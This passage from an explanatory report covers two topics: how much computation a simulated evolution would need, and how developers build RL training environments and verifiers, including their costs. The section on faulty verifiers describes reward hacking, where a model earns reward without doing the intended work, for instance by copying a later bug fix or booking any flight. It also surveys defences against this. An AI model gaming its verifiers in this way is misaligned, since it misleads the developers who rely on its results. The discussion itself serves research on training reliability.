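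This is a reasonable limit on how much information processing life on Earth could have done, in neurons and everywhere else, but a simulation could require more computation. A computer can use far more energy to simulate a process than the process itself uses, as when it calculates the path of a falling stone. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge this, although their summary table lists Erdil's figure as an estimate for simulating the whole Earth.

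Ahuja and Schmidt also revise the energy bound. They estimate how much computation Earth's energy would yield if all of it were used as efficiently as a human body uses food, instead of starting from Landauer's principle. The average joule of sunlight surely yielded less computation than that, so this should be a safe upper limit. They report about 2e40 FLOP, or 6e40 if they use the efficiency of the brain alone. Both are slightly below Cotra's 1e41.

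However, their inputs give a much larger number. Over a billion years, 4e24 joules a year comes to 4e33 joules. A person runs on about 100 watts, and Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 1e15 FLOP per second, so the body gets about 1e13 FLOP from each joule. The total is therefore 4e46 FLOP. The reported 2e40 would be right only if about one joule in two million counted, and the described method makes no such deduction. If we apply Erdil's allowance for energy that evolution didn't use, the result is between 4e43 and 4e44, fairly close to Erdil's own result. The revised bound is therefore poor evidence that Cotra's figure is high enough.

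The largest estimate is Meanderingmoose's, for a simulation of individual atoms. It assumes 1e28 atoms per person, 1e10 people, and a factor of 1e6 to cover other life and the environment, which makes 1e44 atoms. At one FLOP per atom per second for 1e16 seconds, the total is 1e60. (The post prints 1e70, but its own factors multiply to 1e60.)

| What the estimate counts | Calculation | Total FLOP |
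|---|---|---|
| Hardware for one Minecraft world | 5e11 per second × 1e16 seconds | 5e27 |
| Hardware for one simulation of the atmosphere | 4e13 per second × 1e16 seconds | 4e29 |
| Earth's energy at the efficiency of a human body, as reported | 4e33 joules × FLOP per joule | 2e40 |
| Neurons only (the evolution anchor) | 1e25 per second × 1e16 seconds | 1e41 |
| Earth's energy, from Landauer's principle | 1e36 per year × 1e9 years | 1e45 |
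| Every atom in living things and part of their surroundings | 1e44 per second × 1e16 seconds | 1e60 |

Even 1e60 is far too low for a real simulation of atoms. The factor of 1e6 is arbitrary, and 1e44 atoms is less than a thousandth of the number in the oceans. Molecular simulations also usually update every atom about 1e15 times per simulated second, which would raise the total to at least 1e75. But it seems very unlikely that evolving intelligence requires tracking every atom of seawater. According to the post, there is little reason to think developers will ever run into this bound, because human brains already exist as working examples to learn from.

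### How much detail a world needs

Sempere proposed narrowing the range by first working out the least detailed world in which natural selection could be expected to produce intelligence, then calculating how much computation it would take to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt tried this in 2023. They spent about 15 hours on the first step and five on related questions about the computation required, then gave up and reviewed the existing criticisms instead.

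They had considered converting the real environment into FLOP, but rivers and forests weren't produced by arithmetic, so there are no obvious operations to count. They could have started from the compute that current simulators use, but a living planet has far more interacting parts than any simulator handles, and they didn't know how fast the required compute would grow.

Working out the minimum world needed to evolve intelligence was no easier. One idea was to include only the detail that humans, or our ancestors with the sharpest senses, could detect. This would leave out microbes, which are too small to see but have shaped human evolution through disease and digestion. Another was to simulate a smaller area. But conditions inside a small region depend on what happens outside it, and a smaller planet would have fewer habitats and organisms, so useful mutations would appear less often.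 A third was to skip long periods in which little changed, but doing this safely would require knowing which periods mattered for intelligence.

Ahuja and Schmidt eventually decided that the project defeated the purpose of the anchor. The anchor is persuasive because it refers to something that actually happened, and each simplification replaces part of that history with a guess about what is necessary for intelligence. Ngo's hard paths hypothesis is a reason to distrust such guesses, because if only a few environments lead to general intelligence, a simplified Earth may not be one of them.

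### A graphics card for every ten metres

A commenter on Sempere's post asked how good a simulated world we could get without changing Cotra's estimate much, rather than how much compute a world would need. If the neurons take 1e25 FLOP per second, another 4e24 for the environment adds only 40%, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the anchor.

Earth's surface, including the oceans, covers about 5e14 square metres. Dividing the budget by this area gives about 8e9 FLOP per second per square metre, or 8e11 for a 10-by-10-metre square. That is close to 1e12, roughly the power of a good graphics card. The commenter thought this would probably be enough to simulate the physics in great detail.

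The compute budget for the environment looks much smaller when divided among animals. With 1e21 nematodes alive at any moment, each gets only 4,000 FLOP per second for its entire surroundings, less than half of what Cotra allows for its nervous system. Giving every worm 1e11 FLOP per second, still less than Minecraft needs, would raise the total to about 1e48 FLOP.

The commenter doubted that the worms matter much and preferred to think in terms of larger animals. For ten billion human-sized creatures, the budget provides 4e14 FLOP per second each, enough to render nearly photorealistic images. Worms may also need very little computation, because a nematode finds its way mostly by smell and touch. A simulation wouldn't have to render images for it, and a few numbers representing nearby chemicals might be enough.

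But most animals in evolutionary history were small, and their surroundings aren't necessarily simple to simulate. Many nematodes live in soil, and by the rough calculation in the previous section, a robot simulation of digging in one patch of loose ground takes about 1.25e14 FLOP per simulated second. That is more than 100 times the allowance for a whole 10-metre square, which would also have to contain about 200 million worms.

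Sempere and other commenters raised further problems:

- Animals, water and air move from one square to the next, so the computers would constantly have to exchange information. Separate 10-metre rooms would avoid this, but nothing could migrate.
- The commenter suggested saving computation by simulating empty areas less often. Sempere accepted this but worried about keeping the world consistent. If a herd returns to a valley after ten years, the grass has to have grown back, and the simulation has to remember what the valley was like.
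- Animals affect each other and their environment, which makes it harder to split the work among many computers. To get through 600 million years in six years, the whole world would have to run 100 million times faster than real time.

The commenter replied that elapsed time doesn't matter in a thought experiment about whether a certain amount of computation would be enough. That is fair, but Cotra's forecast uses the anchor to estimate dates. If a developer could afford the computation in 2090 but needed several more decades to carry it out, the date would be wrong even if the estimate of 1e41 were right.

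Another reply was that the computation needed for simulation may fall more slowly than the computation needed for learning. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, which comes mainly from image classifiers, may not apply to programs that simulate mud or weather. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* estimates that Cotra's assumptions imply a reduction in computation of about 3,000-fold over 30 years. If this applied to the neurons but the software for the world didn't improve at all, the computation per simulated second would fall only 3.5-fold, from 1.4e25 to about 4e24, and nearly all of what remained would go to the world.

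The commenter thought that simulation could also improve faster than learning, and noted that Cotra's spreadsheet lets users choose a different rate of progress for each anchor. A critic answered that this option doesn't make the original rates right. Both said the anchor barely affected their own forecasts.

### Doing better than natural selection

The calculations so far assume that a simulation would have to be as wasteful as nature. Cotra gives two ways a designer could make it less wasteful.

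The number of animals in nature depends on how much food and space there is, and nothing keeps it near the number that would evolve intelligence with the least computation. Cotra thinks populations were probably far larger than that. Simulating the neurons of a hundredth as many worms would take a hundredth of the computation, and the worms could perhaps live in a smaller simulated world.

Natural selection is also a very noisy test of intelligence, because a clever animal can still be struck by lightning. Suppose that slightly better learners survive to breed 50.5% of the time and the others 50% of the time. Clearly distinguishing that difference from chance would take about 80,000 animals of each type. If a designer instead gives them a learning test that 60% of the better learners and 50% of the others pass, 200 of each are enough.

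The commenter who proposed the graphics cards wouldn't have been surprised if savings of this kind reduced the cost by six orders of magnitude. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic of Cotra's report, considered evolutionary algorithms so inefficient compared with modern training that he cut the anchor's weight to 3%, according to Ahuja and Schmidt.

We shouldn't simply subtract these savings from 1e41, though, because Cotra left them out on purpose, partly to make up for computation that the anchor might be missing. Her examples are the evolution of cells that preceded true neurons, and the DNA of early animals, which could take more computation to simulate than their few neurons would. Cotra calls this omission "an easy fudge". Anyone who subtracts the savings also has to add the missing computation, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

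The savings also depend on knowing what to select for. A learning test is a good substitute for survival only if the animals that pass it are progressing toward general intelligence. If the test rewards a narrow trick, the designer will efficiently evolve that trick rather than general intelligence.

### How much the forecast moves

The anchor has only a 10% weight in Cotra's forecast, so even a huge error in it has a small effect. Taken alone, it gives a 50% chance that the computation will be affordable by about 2090, according to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, and the chance stays near 50% after that. It therefore contributes about 5 percentage points to the forecast for 2100. If simulating a world proved unaffordable this century, Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2100 would fall from almost 80% to about 75%. The probability by 2052 would fall from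 50% to no lower than 45%, because the anchor's own probability is still below 50% in that year.

Sempere suggests changes of a similar size. People who track their forecasts in a spreadsheet and don't much care about the evolution anchor might change those forecasts by 0.1%. Those who relied heavily on Cotra's report and now replace this anchor with a much longer one might change theirs by 10%.

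The objection matters much more to anyone who uses the anchor as a firm upper bound. They argue that by around the end of the century developers will be able to afford as much computation as evolution used, that this is sure to be enough, and that transformative AI will therefore very probably arrive by then. Sempere had found this persuasive because it seems to need few assumptions about AI. Someone who distrusts every forecast about neural networks might still accept that rerunning evolution would work.

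If the true requirement is 1e45 instead of 1e41, this argument no longer supports a date in this century. In Cotra's forecast, algorithms stop improving after about 45 years and computation stops getting cheaper after about 50. From then on, the largest affordable training run grows only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 78 years, so the 10,000-fold increase from 1e41 to 1e45 would take more than three centuries.

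Karnofsky's forecast relies partly on the evolution anchor. He would be "significantly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2100, partly because developers could by then afford as many computations as all animals in history performed combined, which he describes as a way to re-create the progress made by natural selection. Those computations could re-create it only if simulating the animals' environment took almost no additional computation. But he also relies on developers having 80 years to find better algorithms and collect training data, and he puts the probability of transformative AI by 2100 at only about two in three.

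The commenter with the graphics cards had assumed that everyone treated the anchor as a loose limit, and was surprised that some people gave it much more weight. Adding six orders of magnitude would hardly affect a loose limit. The increase matters even less to forecasters who, like Kokotajlo, expect developers to automate coding within a few years, because they don't expect anyone to need a training run anywhere near 1e41 FLOP.

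## Environments generated by algorithms and language models

The environment in which humans evolved kept producing new problems without a designer, because each species that adapted changed the surroundings of the others. Developers cannot copy a planet, but they can write programs that generate new environments. These programs differ mainly in how much of the environment they generate. The simplest vary only a few numbers in an environment that a person designed, while the most recent use a language model to invent the setting, write the software, set the tasks and write the verifier.

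### From random mazes to evolving terrain

Game designers have long used *procedural generation*, in which a program produces levels from a template. Domain randomization, which OpenAI used to train its robot hand, is a basic form of it.

Randomly generated environments vary a lot but have little structure. Suppose a program places a block in each square of a ten-by-ten grid with probability 1/4. The chance that a particular row becomes a wall with exactly one gap is about one in 35,000, so an agent trained on these grids will hardly ever need to look for a gap in a wall. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) gives this as a reason why such an agent fails in a maze.

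Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, had levels and agents develop together. Each agent controls a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. A few numbers describe each obstacle course: the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, then repeats three steps:

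1. It copies courses on which the walker scores at least 200 and changes some of their numbers at random. It keeps a new course only if the walker that starts there scores between 50 and 300, which excludes courses that are currently hopeless or trivial.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on each other's courses and replaces the resident walker if a visitor does better.

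A score of 230 counts as solving a course. The researchers took three hard courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each. The best scores in five runs were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so these had learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles. This is a small example of the local minimum Ngo worried about, and POET's other courses provided a way around it.

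Training walkers on courses that progressed directly toward the hard ones didn't work either. *Enhanced POET* (2020) describes moving walkers between courses as essential to solving the most difficult ones. Sometimes the best preparation for a course was a quite different one that a human designer might not have chosen.

POET could only adjust a fixed set of parameters, though, so it would never have invented a ladder, however long it ran. *AI-GAs* (2019) notes that POET's courses differed only in ruggedness and in the sizes of gaps and obstacles, which was too simple to produce great diversity. Competition between agents, as in hide-and-seek, doesn't remove this limit. Wang and colleagues argue that no amount of competition at a fixed task such as Go will produce an AI that can write poetry or invent mathematics, so the environments and their rewards have to change too.

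### Choosing levels by regret

POET relied on score limits that people had chosen. Dennis and colleagues instead used *regret*, the best return anyone could achieve on a level minus the return the agent achieves. They called the general problem of choosing levels automatically *unsupervised environment design*. Suppose a generator can offer an agent four mazes:

| Maze | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
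|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| One wall with a door | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Winding corridor | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Goal completely walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A random generator spends a quarter of its time on each of the four mazes. A generator rewarded for making the agent fail picks the maze with the walled-off goal, where the agent learns nothing because it can't reach the goal. If the generator is instead rewarded for regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score, it picks the winding corridor. Once the agent learns to score 0.75 there, the regret falls to 0.05, and the maze with a door in its wall becomes the most useful for training.

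In practice, nobody knows the best achievable return. PAIRED, a method proposed by Dennis and colleagues, therefore trains a second agent on the same levels and estimates regret as the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average. The generator and the second agent are rewarded for widening this gap, and the first agent for narrowing it. The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. In the experiments, agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random levels or on levels designed to make them fail.

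The estimate can't distinguish a maze that is solvable but too hard for both agents from an impossible one. The developer also still decides what a level can contain, so PAIRED can learn where to put the walls but can't add a locked door and a key.

### XLand and an agent that experiments

DeepMind's XLand gave the generator many more elements to combine. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a three-dimensional world with several floors, ramps and movable objects. Each task combines a layout, a game and sometimes other players. A game gives each player a goal built by joining simple relations, such as "hold the purple sphere" or "see the opponent", with "and" and "or". Hide-and-seek needs only two goals, with one player trying to see the other and the other trying not to be seen.

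The generator proposes tasks at random and tests each one by running ten episodes with the agent and ten with a player that acts randomly. It rejects the task if the agent already does very well, if the agent doesn't reliably beat the random player, or if the random player does well. In one experiment, removing this selection lowered the agent's scores on its weaker tasks by about 65%. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the fifth and final generation trained on 3.4 million tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds.

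The final agent earned some reward on every held-out task that a person could do, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, though reaching the goal for one time step out of 900 was enough to count. In one test, an agent had to keep a ball from touching the floor at the bottom of a slope, without holding it. A fourth-generation agent lifted the ball and let it drop, which earned reward only while the ball was in the air. The fifth-generation agent often pinned the ball against a wall with its body, which was much closer to what the designers wanted.

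By Zhang and colleagues' definition, most of XLand's variety was in tasks rather than environments, because the world always responded to the agent in the same way. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's follow-up, added rules that differ from game to game. For example, putting a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The agent, called AdA, may not be shown the rules, in which case it has to discover them by experiment. It gets several tries at each task and remembers earlier tries, but its weights don't change between them.

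AdA improved with more tries on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. On 30 tasks written by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the humans complained of lag. This partly meets Cotra's 2022 test of learning a new game within a few hours. AdA learned entirely through RL, without any human text, and had over 200 times as many weights as the agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, so it is better evidence about learning from scratch.

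However, AdA's new games used familiar objects and controls, and each try lasted at most 40 seconds. AdA failed at a task that required using one object to move another, though people could do it. Such situations were extremely rare in XLand, even though the system could generate more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. AdA learned quickly within one toy world, but the experiment didn't test whether this ability would help it outside that world.

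### Language models as designers

In all these systems, people built the parts and a program combined them. A language model can write new parts, because it can program and its training text covers many settings, from airlines to dental practices. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three starting points for generated software environments: existing sets of problems, simplified copies of real systems such as websites, and settings invented from scratch.

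A language model can also act as the simulator. *SynthTools* (2025) provides 6,800 environments in which language models imitate software tools. The pipelines below instead have a model write ordinary programs with databases, so a booking made in one step is still there in the next.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-World*, describe a complete pipeline of this kind, developed at Renmin University of China and the technology company ByteDance:

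1. **Propose.** The researchers collect themes from descriptions of existing software tools and from companies' product plans.
2. **Build.** For each theme, an AI agent searches the web for real data and puts it in a database. Another agent writes tools for reading and changing the data, along with tests for each tool. The pipeline discards any tool that doesn't run or that fails at least half its tests.
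3. **Write tasks.** The pipeline chooses a series of tools whose outputs feed into each other, runs them and records the result. A language model then writes a request that leads to this result without naming the tools. For more complicated tasks, the model writes the request first, then a program that solves it and another that checks answers.
4. **Test.** An agent attempts each task five times. The task stays only if at least two attempts agree on the answer or pass the check.
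5. **Adjust the difficulty.** The pipeline uses longer series of tools and rewrites requests to give fewer hints.
6. **Train.** The model first imitates 40,000 recorded attempts by a ByteDance model, then practises by RL on about 5,000 tasks.

The result was 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. A strong ByteDance model, given ten attempts at each task, solved most of them only once. That is surprising if a different agent had already succeeded in two of five attempts. Either the difficulty adjustments made the tasks much harder or some of the recorded answers are wrong.

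*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started with only the names of 100 popular websites. GPT-5 used these names to invent 1,000 settings with ten tasks each, then wrote the software that the tasks required. When a program failed to run, GPT-5 was given the error message and tried again, up to five times. The average environment had about 2,000 lines of code and 35 tools, and every hundred environments cost about $57 in GPT-5 fees.

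Large developers use similar methods. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a leading Chinese open-weight model, describes 1,827 generated environments with 4,417 tasks for general tool use. For programming, DeepSeek extracted 24,667 tasks from public records of bugs and fixes in real software projects. An AI agent set up the software, but people had created the problems. Generated environments are most useful where no such records exist.

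### How well the skills carry over

Both research groups trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, and tested it on benchmarks they hadn't trained it on. Both also tested models trained with EnvScaler, an earlier pipeline with 191 generated environments. Dong and colleagues also tested the Agent World Model version. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Tested by | Original model | EnvScaler | Agent World Model | Agent-World |
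|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | Wang and colleagues | 26.4 | 39.4 | 33.5 | |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | Dong and colleagues | 26.2 | 37.9 | 34.4 | 54.6 |
| Calling software functions (BFCL v3) | Wang and colleagues | 53.8 | 36.8 | 65.9 | |
| Calling software functions (BFCL v4) | Dong and colleagues | 40.4 | 47.6 | 40.0 | 51.4 |
| Working with real software (MCP-Universe) | Wang and colleagues | 6.7 | 5.6 | 11.2 | |
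| Working with real software (MCP-Mark) | Dong and colleagues | 2.4 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 8.9 |

For Agent-World's customer service score, the paper prints an average of 61.8, but its three component scores average 54.6.

The customer service results are the most convincing because two groups tested the same models and got nearly the same scores. Training in generated environments clearly helped on these tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler had an advantage because it built its environments from existing tasks, which may overlap with the benchmark.

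The groups got different results on function calls. Agent World Model raised the score by 12 points in its developers' test and not at all in the other group's. The two tests used different versions of the benchmark, but the tool interface is another likely explanation. The developers, Wang and colleagues, adapted their test to the type of interface used in their environments, and the original model then got only about 60% of the simplest calls right, compared with 90% in the other group's test. The developers' test showed a gain of 26.7 points on the simplest tasks and only 1.1 on the hardest, so much of the improvement may come from learning to use that interface.

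Agent-World has the highest scores, but some of its improvement may come from imitating 40,000 attempts by a stronger model. Neither group trained a copy of its model on an equal number of environments built by people, so these results don't show whether generated environments are as good. The models are also small. On MCP-Mark, GPT-5.2 scored 53.1%, about six times the score of the best model in the table.

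### Models that set their own problems

A fixed set of tasks becomes less useful as the model masters it, and one solution is to have the model keep writing new ones. In Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, a language model writes short programs and puzzles about them, such as predicting a program's output for a given input. Running the program gives the correct answer. The model gets no reward for writing puzzles that it always or never solves. This encourages puzzles at the edge of its ability, much as PAIRED's reward does for its generator. This training uses no problems written by people, although the model has already learned from human text.

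In *EnvLunch* (2026), the agent has to reproduce the outcome of a series of actions it never saw, so the tasks don't need written questions. Each task is known to be possible because those actions have already produced the outcome, and the environment can check whether the agent has matched it. *EnvLunch* reports that even when the original actions have no purpose, reproducing their outcomes trains habits of interaction that help with ordinary tasks.

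In Dong and colleagues' method, an AI agent examines a trained model's failures on newly generated tasks, identifies the environments where the model does worst, and writes instructions for generating more tasks like the ones it failed. Two rounds of this raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on a database test from 29.5% to 36.3% and then to 38.1%. The EnvScaler model's score rose from 9.5% to 13.9% and then to 15.1%. For both models, the second round helped much less than the first.

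### Broken environments and faulty verifiers

Generated software often has bugs. Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 of their environments, which found bugs in 74% and 83% of them. Most of the bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs, but they made 11.5% to 14% of the tasks impossible. For EnvScaler, the models' estimate of the share of impossible tasks was 47% to 57%. EnvScaler's model still did better at customer service, so a collection with many broken tasks can be useful, since an impossible task mostly wastes computation.

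A verifier that accepts bad work is more harmful, because it leads to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the task's author intended. Suppose an agent's task is to book the cheapest suitable flight, but the verifier only checks that a new booking exists. Training will then reinforce booking any flight.

Verifier errors do the most harm on difficult tasks. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one in 100 failed attempts. If the model solves a task half the time, only about 1% of the rewarded attempts are failures. If it solves the task once in 1,000 attempts, about 91% of them are, and training will mostly teach the model to produce failed attempts that the verifier accepts. A verifier that worked well on earlier tasks may therefore be dangerous to use as the tasks get harder.

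Developers have several partial remedies for faulty verifiers. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) accepts a generated task only if its reference solution earns the full reward. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) specifies the exact location and format of every output file, so that a correct answer doesn't fail because of its file name. These checks catch verifiers that are too strict, but not those that are too lenient. XLand's comparison with a random player helps detect lenient verifiers, since random actions shouldn't earn much reward.

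*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a more thorough process. One agent builds the task and removes anything that could reveal the solution. Several others attempt it, and an inspector reads their attempts, looking for factual errors, tests that don't match the instructions and ways to cheat. A repair agent fixes any problems, and the task goes through inspection again. The process can still miss a way to cheat that neither the inspector nor the agents attempting the task thought of, and a model in training may make far more attempts than those agents did.

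Wang and colleagues measured how much the verifier matters by training three copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, each with a different verifier. The original model scored 54.9% on function calls. Training with a language model as the only judge lowered the score to 51.9%, while training with a program that compared the database before and after each attempt raised it to 55.7%. When the language model judged each attempt using the program's findings, the score rose to 64.5%. On customer service, only this combined verifier improved the score.

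The combined verifier was not perfectly reliable either. Wang and colleagues had it judge 100 attempts five times each. Its verdicts were inconsistent for 9.2% of the attempts with GPT-5.1 as the judge, 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% with an open-weight Qwen model. A judge can also give the same wrong verdict every time, so agents could fool it more or less often than these figures.

A generator also can't make reliable tasks that are too hard for it to solve if the answer key is its own solution. It can avoid this limit by working backwards, starting with an answer and building the problem from it. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, which are much harder to find than the product. Agent-World's chains of tools and *EnvLunch* use the same idea. Nobody knows how to work backwards from an original scientific theory or a good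 business plan, so such tasks still need a judge who can recognise good work.

### How far more environments help

A language model asked for a thousand environments may produce only variations on a familiar one. *AutoGym* (2026) warns that tasks written in one pass often have convoluted wording but are easy for a model of similar ability to solve, which makes their difficulty "largely cosmetic".

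Measures of variety can also be misleading, because environments with completely different code can teach the same skill. Wang and colleagues found no duplicated functions and almost no overlap in tool names across the code of their 1,000 environments, but their pipeline had selected settings in which the main work is to create, read, update and delete records. Booking software for a dentist and stock software for a florist can both teach that skill.

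Training may also make a model worse at anything the generated tasks leave out. Agent World Model had no tasks where the right response was to refuse, and its reward for correctly formatted tool calls discouraged refusals. On a test of whether a model avoids inappropriate tool calls, the 8-billion-weight model's score fell from 76.4% to 70.8%, although the smaller and larger models' scores hardly changed.

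Even so, performance has kept improving as the number of environments has grown, at least within the range tested so far:

| System | Range tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model, 4 billion weights | 10, 100 and 526 environments | Worse than no training with 10, much better with 100 and better still with 526 |
| Agent-World, 8 billion weights | 0 to 1,978 environments | Average on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after 500 |
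| AdA | 200 million and 25 billion tasks | Higher scores with the larger pool, especially for larger networks |

Agent-World's average overstates how broad the improvement was. Half of the total gain came from one web search test, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. The starting score is also that of the original model, before it learned by imitation, so the increase includes the effect of that training. *SPADE* (2026) cites another example, Endless Terminals, which generated 3,255 command-line tasks. Performance improved substantially as the number of tasks grew, and some of the improvement transferred to a separate benchmark.

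For language models, the evidence in the table stops at about 2,000 environments and models with 8 billion weights, so it doesn't show whether 200,000 similar environments would help a leading model much. Results from XLand give a reason to doubt that they would. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compared two equally large sets of tasks and found that the simpler set limited how much agents gained from larger networks. A generator that produces only booking systems might reach a similar limit, even if every system is different.

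## The cost of building environments and the supply of good tasks

The Agent World Model pipeline produced environments for about 57 cents each, with ten tasks per environment. Yet AI developers often pay $200 to $2,000 for a single task made by people. A poor task can waste the computation used to train on it, and builders say good tasks are hard to produce in large numbers.

### What makes a task useful

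A useful task resembles the work the developer wants the model to do. One researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that many environments are useless because their builders had an AI write a buggy copy of a website. Coding tasks have become more realistic. Early ones supplied a bug and some tests, while newer ones may include the tools a programming team uses to review code and track work.

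The task also has to be hard but possible. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is about 73%. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so builders may have a second person try to solve it without seeing the answer. Good tasks also become too easy as models improve, and the developer may drop a task for harder ones once a model solves it about 70% of the time.

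Interviewees consistently said that the most important quality of an environment is resistance to reward hacking. For example, a model that is supposed to fix a bug may find a later version of the project and copy the fix. A founder of a company that sells environments said that ruling out such tricks takes "many many iterations". Even a model that passes the tests without cheating may not have done good work, because some programs that pass are much better designed than others.

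Finally, a new task has to train something that the existing tasks don't. A developer can generate any number of primary-school arithmetic problems, but one more wouldn't improve a leading model. One researcher also wanted the tasks to draw on common skills rather than be completely unrelated.

Few drafts meet all these requirements. If half of the drafts meet each of the four requirements, and the requirements are independent, only one draft in 16 is useful.

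### Who builds tasks and what they charge

The research firm SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 new companies that sell environments. They compete with older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which can quickly assemble a large workforce. In early 2024, for instance, the data company Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, according to *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge. AI developers also build environments themselves, which keeps their plans secret and avoids paying a supplier's profit margin. Some work with companies that know their own software best, as Anthropic does with Benchling, which makes software for biologists.

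Tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, according to Barber and Denain's interviews. Complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000. Two founders said that a buyer who wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

The software in which the tasks take place costs extra. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a website copy at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product like Slack, the workplace messaging service. The cost per task falls when many tasks share the software. A $300,000 copy that supports 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each, while a $20,000 website that supports 200 adds $100.

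Builders disagree about what is scarce. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the main difficulty is managing them and checking their work. A researcher at a newer AI developer, who buys such work, agreed that supervisors are hard to find, and worried that contractors might secretly have language models do the job. But Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs sells environments to leading developers, said in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that the limit is the supply of experts. His company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and the number it can hire is limited. Both views could be right, since experts in some fields, such as accounting, are much more common than top security specialists. Sellers benefit if buyers think good tasks are scarce, so the researcher's agreement is better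 evidence than the sellers' own claims.

### Spending on tasks and on computation

In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the prices above, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, ignoring the cost of shared software.

Computation costs far more than environments. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion. A $1 billion budget for environments would be about a quarter of the 2025 training cost but only 2.5% of the 2026 annual rate, which presumably also includes the cost of serving customers.

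OpenAI's figures are similar in scale. Its president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for research and development alone.

These comparisons leave out the data that developers make themselves. Transformer reports that developers spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and cites guesses that generating data uses about 20% of their computation. If that share applied to OpenAI's $19 billion, it would add nearly $4 billion.

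Tasks can be the bottleneck even though they make up a small share of spending. But if money achieved more when spent on tasks than on chips, we should expect developers to shift spending from chips to tasks. They may not do so because more money wouldn't quickly produce more *good* tasks. This fits what builders say about quality control, and it would mean that more spending eases the bottleneck only slowly.

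### Would better environments bring a jump in ability?

Some people expect AI to improve much faster than its past trend once developers have good RL environments. They argue that RL has so far relied on very poor ones because developers couldn't get enough decent ones quickly. Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, replies that the trend already includes this kind of improvement. Much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 probably came from better environments, and AI needs a steady supply of such advances, each of which can feel like a breakthrough to the people working on it, just to keep improving at its usual rate.

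Greenblatt argues that even if developers only recently started to take environments seriously, the extra effort would come from other projects that were probably almost as useful. Progress would jump only if environments had been badly neglected and were a much better use of resources than everything else, and Greenblatt saw little public evidence of that.

We can check the prediction against METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Greenblatt extrapolated that models would complete half of all month-long tasks in about three years, if the tasks were self-contained and easy to check. A month has 160 working hours, so the horizon would have to double about every five and a half months.

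METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports faster progress, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working month around September 2027, about a year ahead of Greenblatt's extrapolation.

Progress sped up but remained steady, with no sudden leap. A doubling time of 3.6 months means a tenfold increase each year, the same rate already given in *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026. Epoch AI also found an acceleration, mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers have concentrated their RL. So RL does seem to have raised progress above the older trend, as Greenblatt partly conceded for 2025. We can't tell how much of this came from better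 environments and how much from using more computation for RL.

### Whether AI can build its own environments

Greenblatt also considered whether AI might soon build good environments by itself, which could speed up progress sharply. In 2025, models seemed likely to struggle with this. Greenblatt expected them to help people make mediocre environments long before they could make good ones alone, so any effect should grow gradually.

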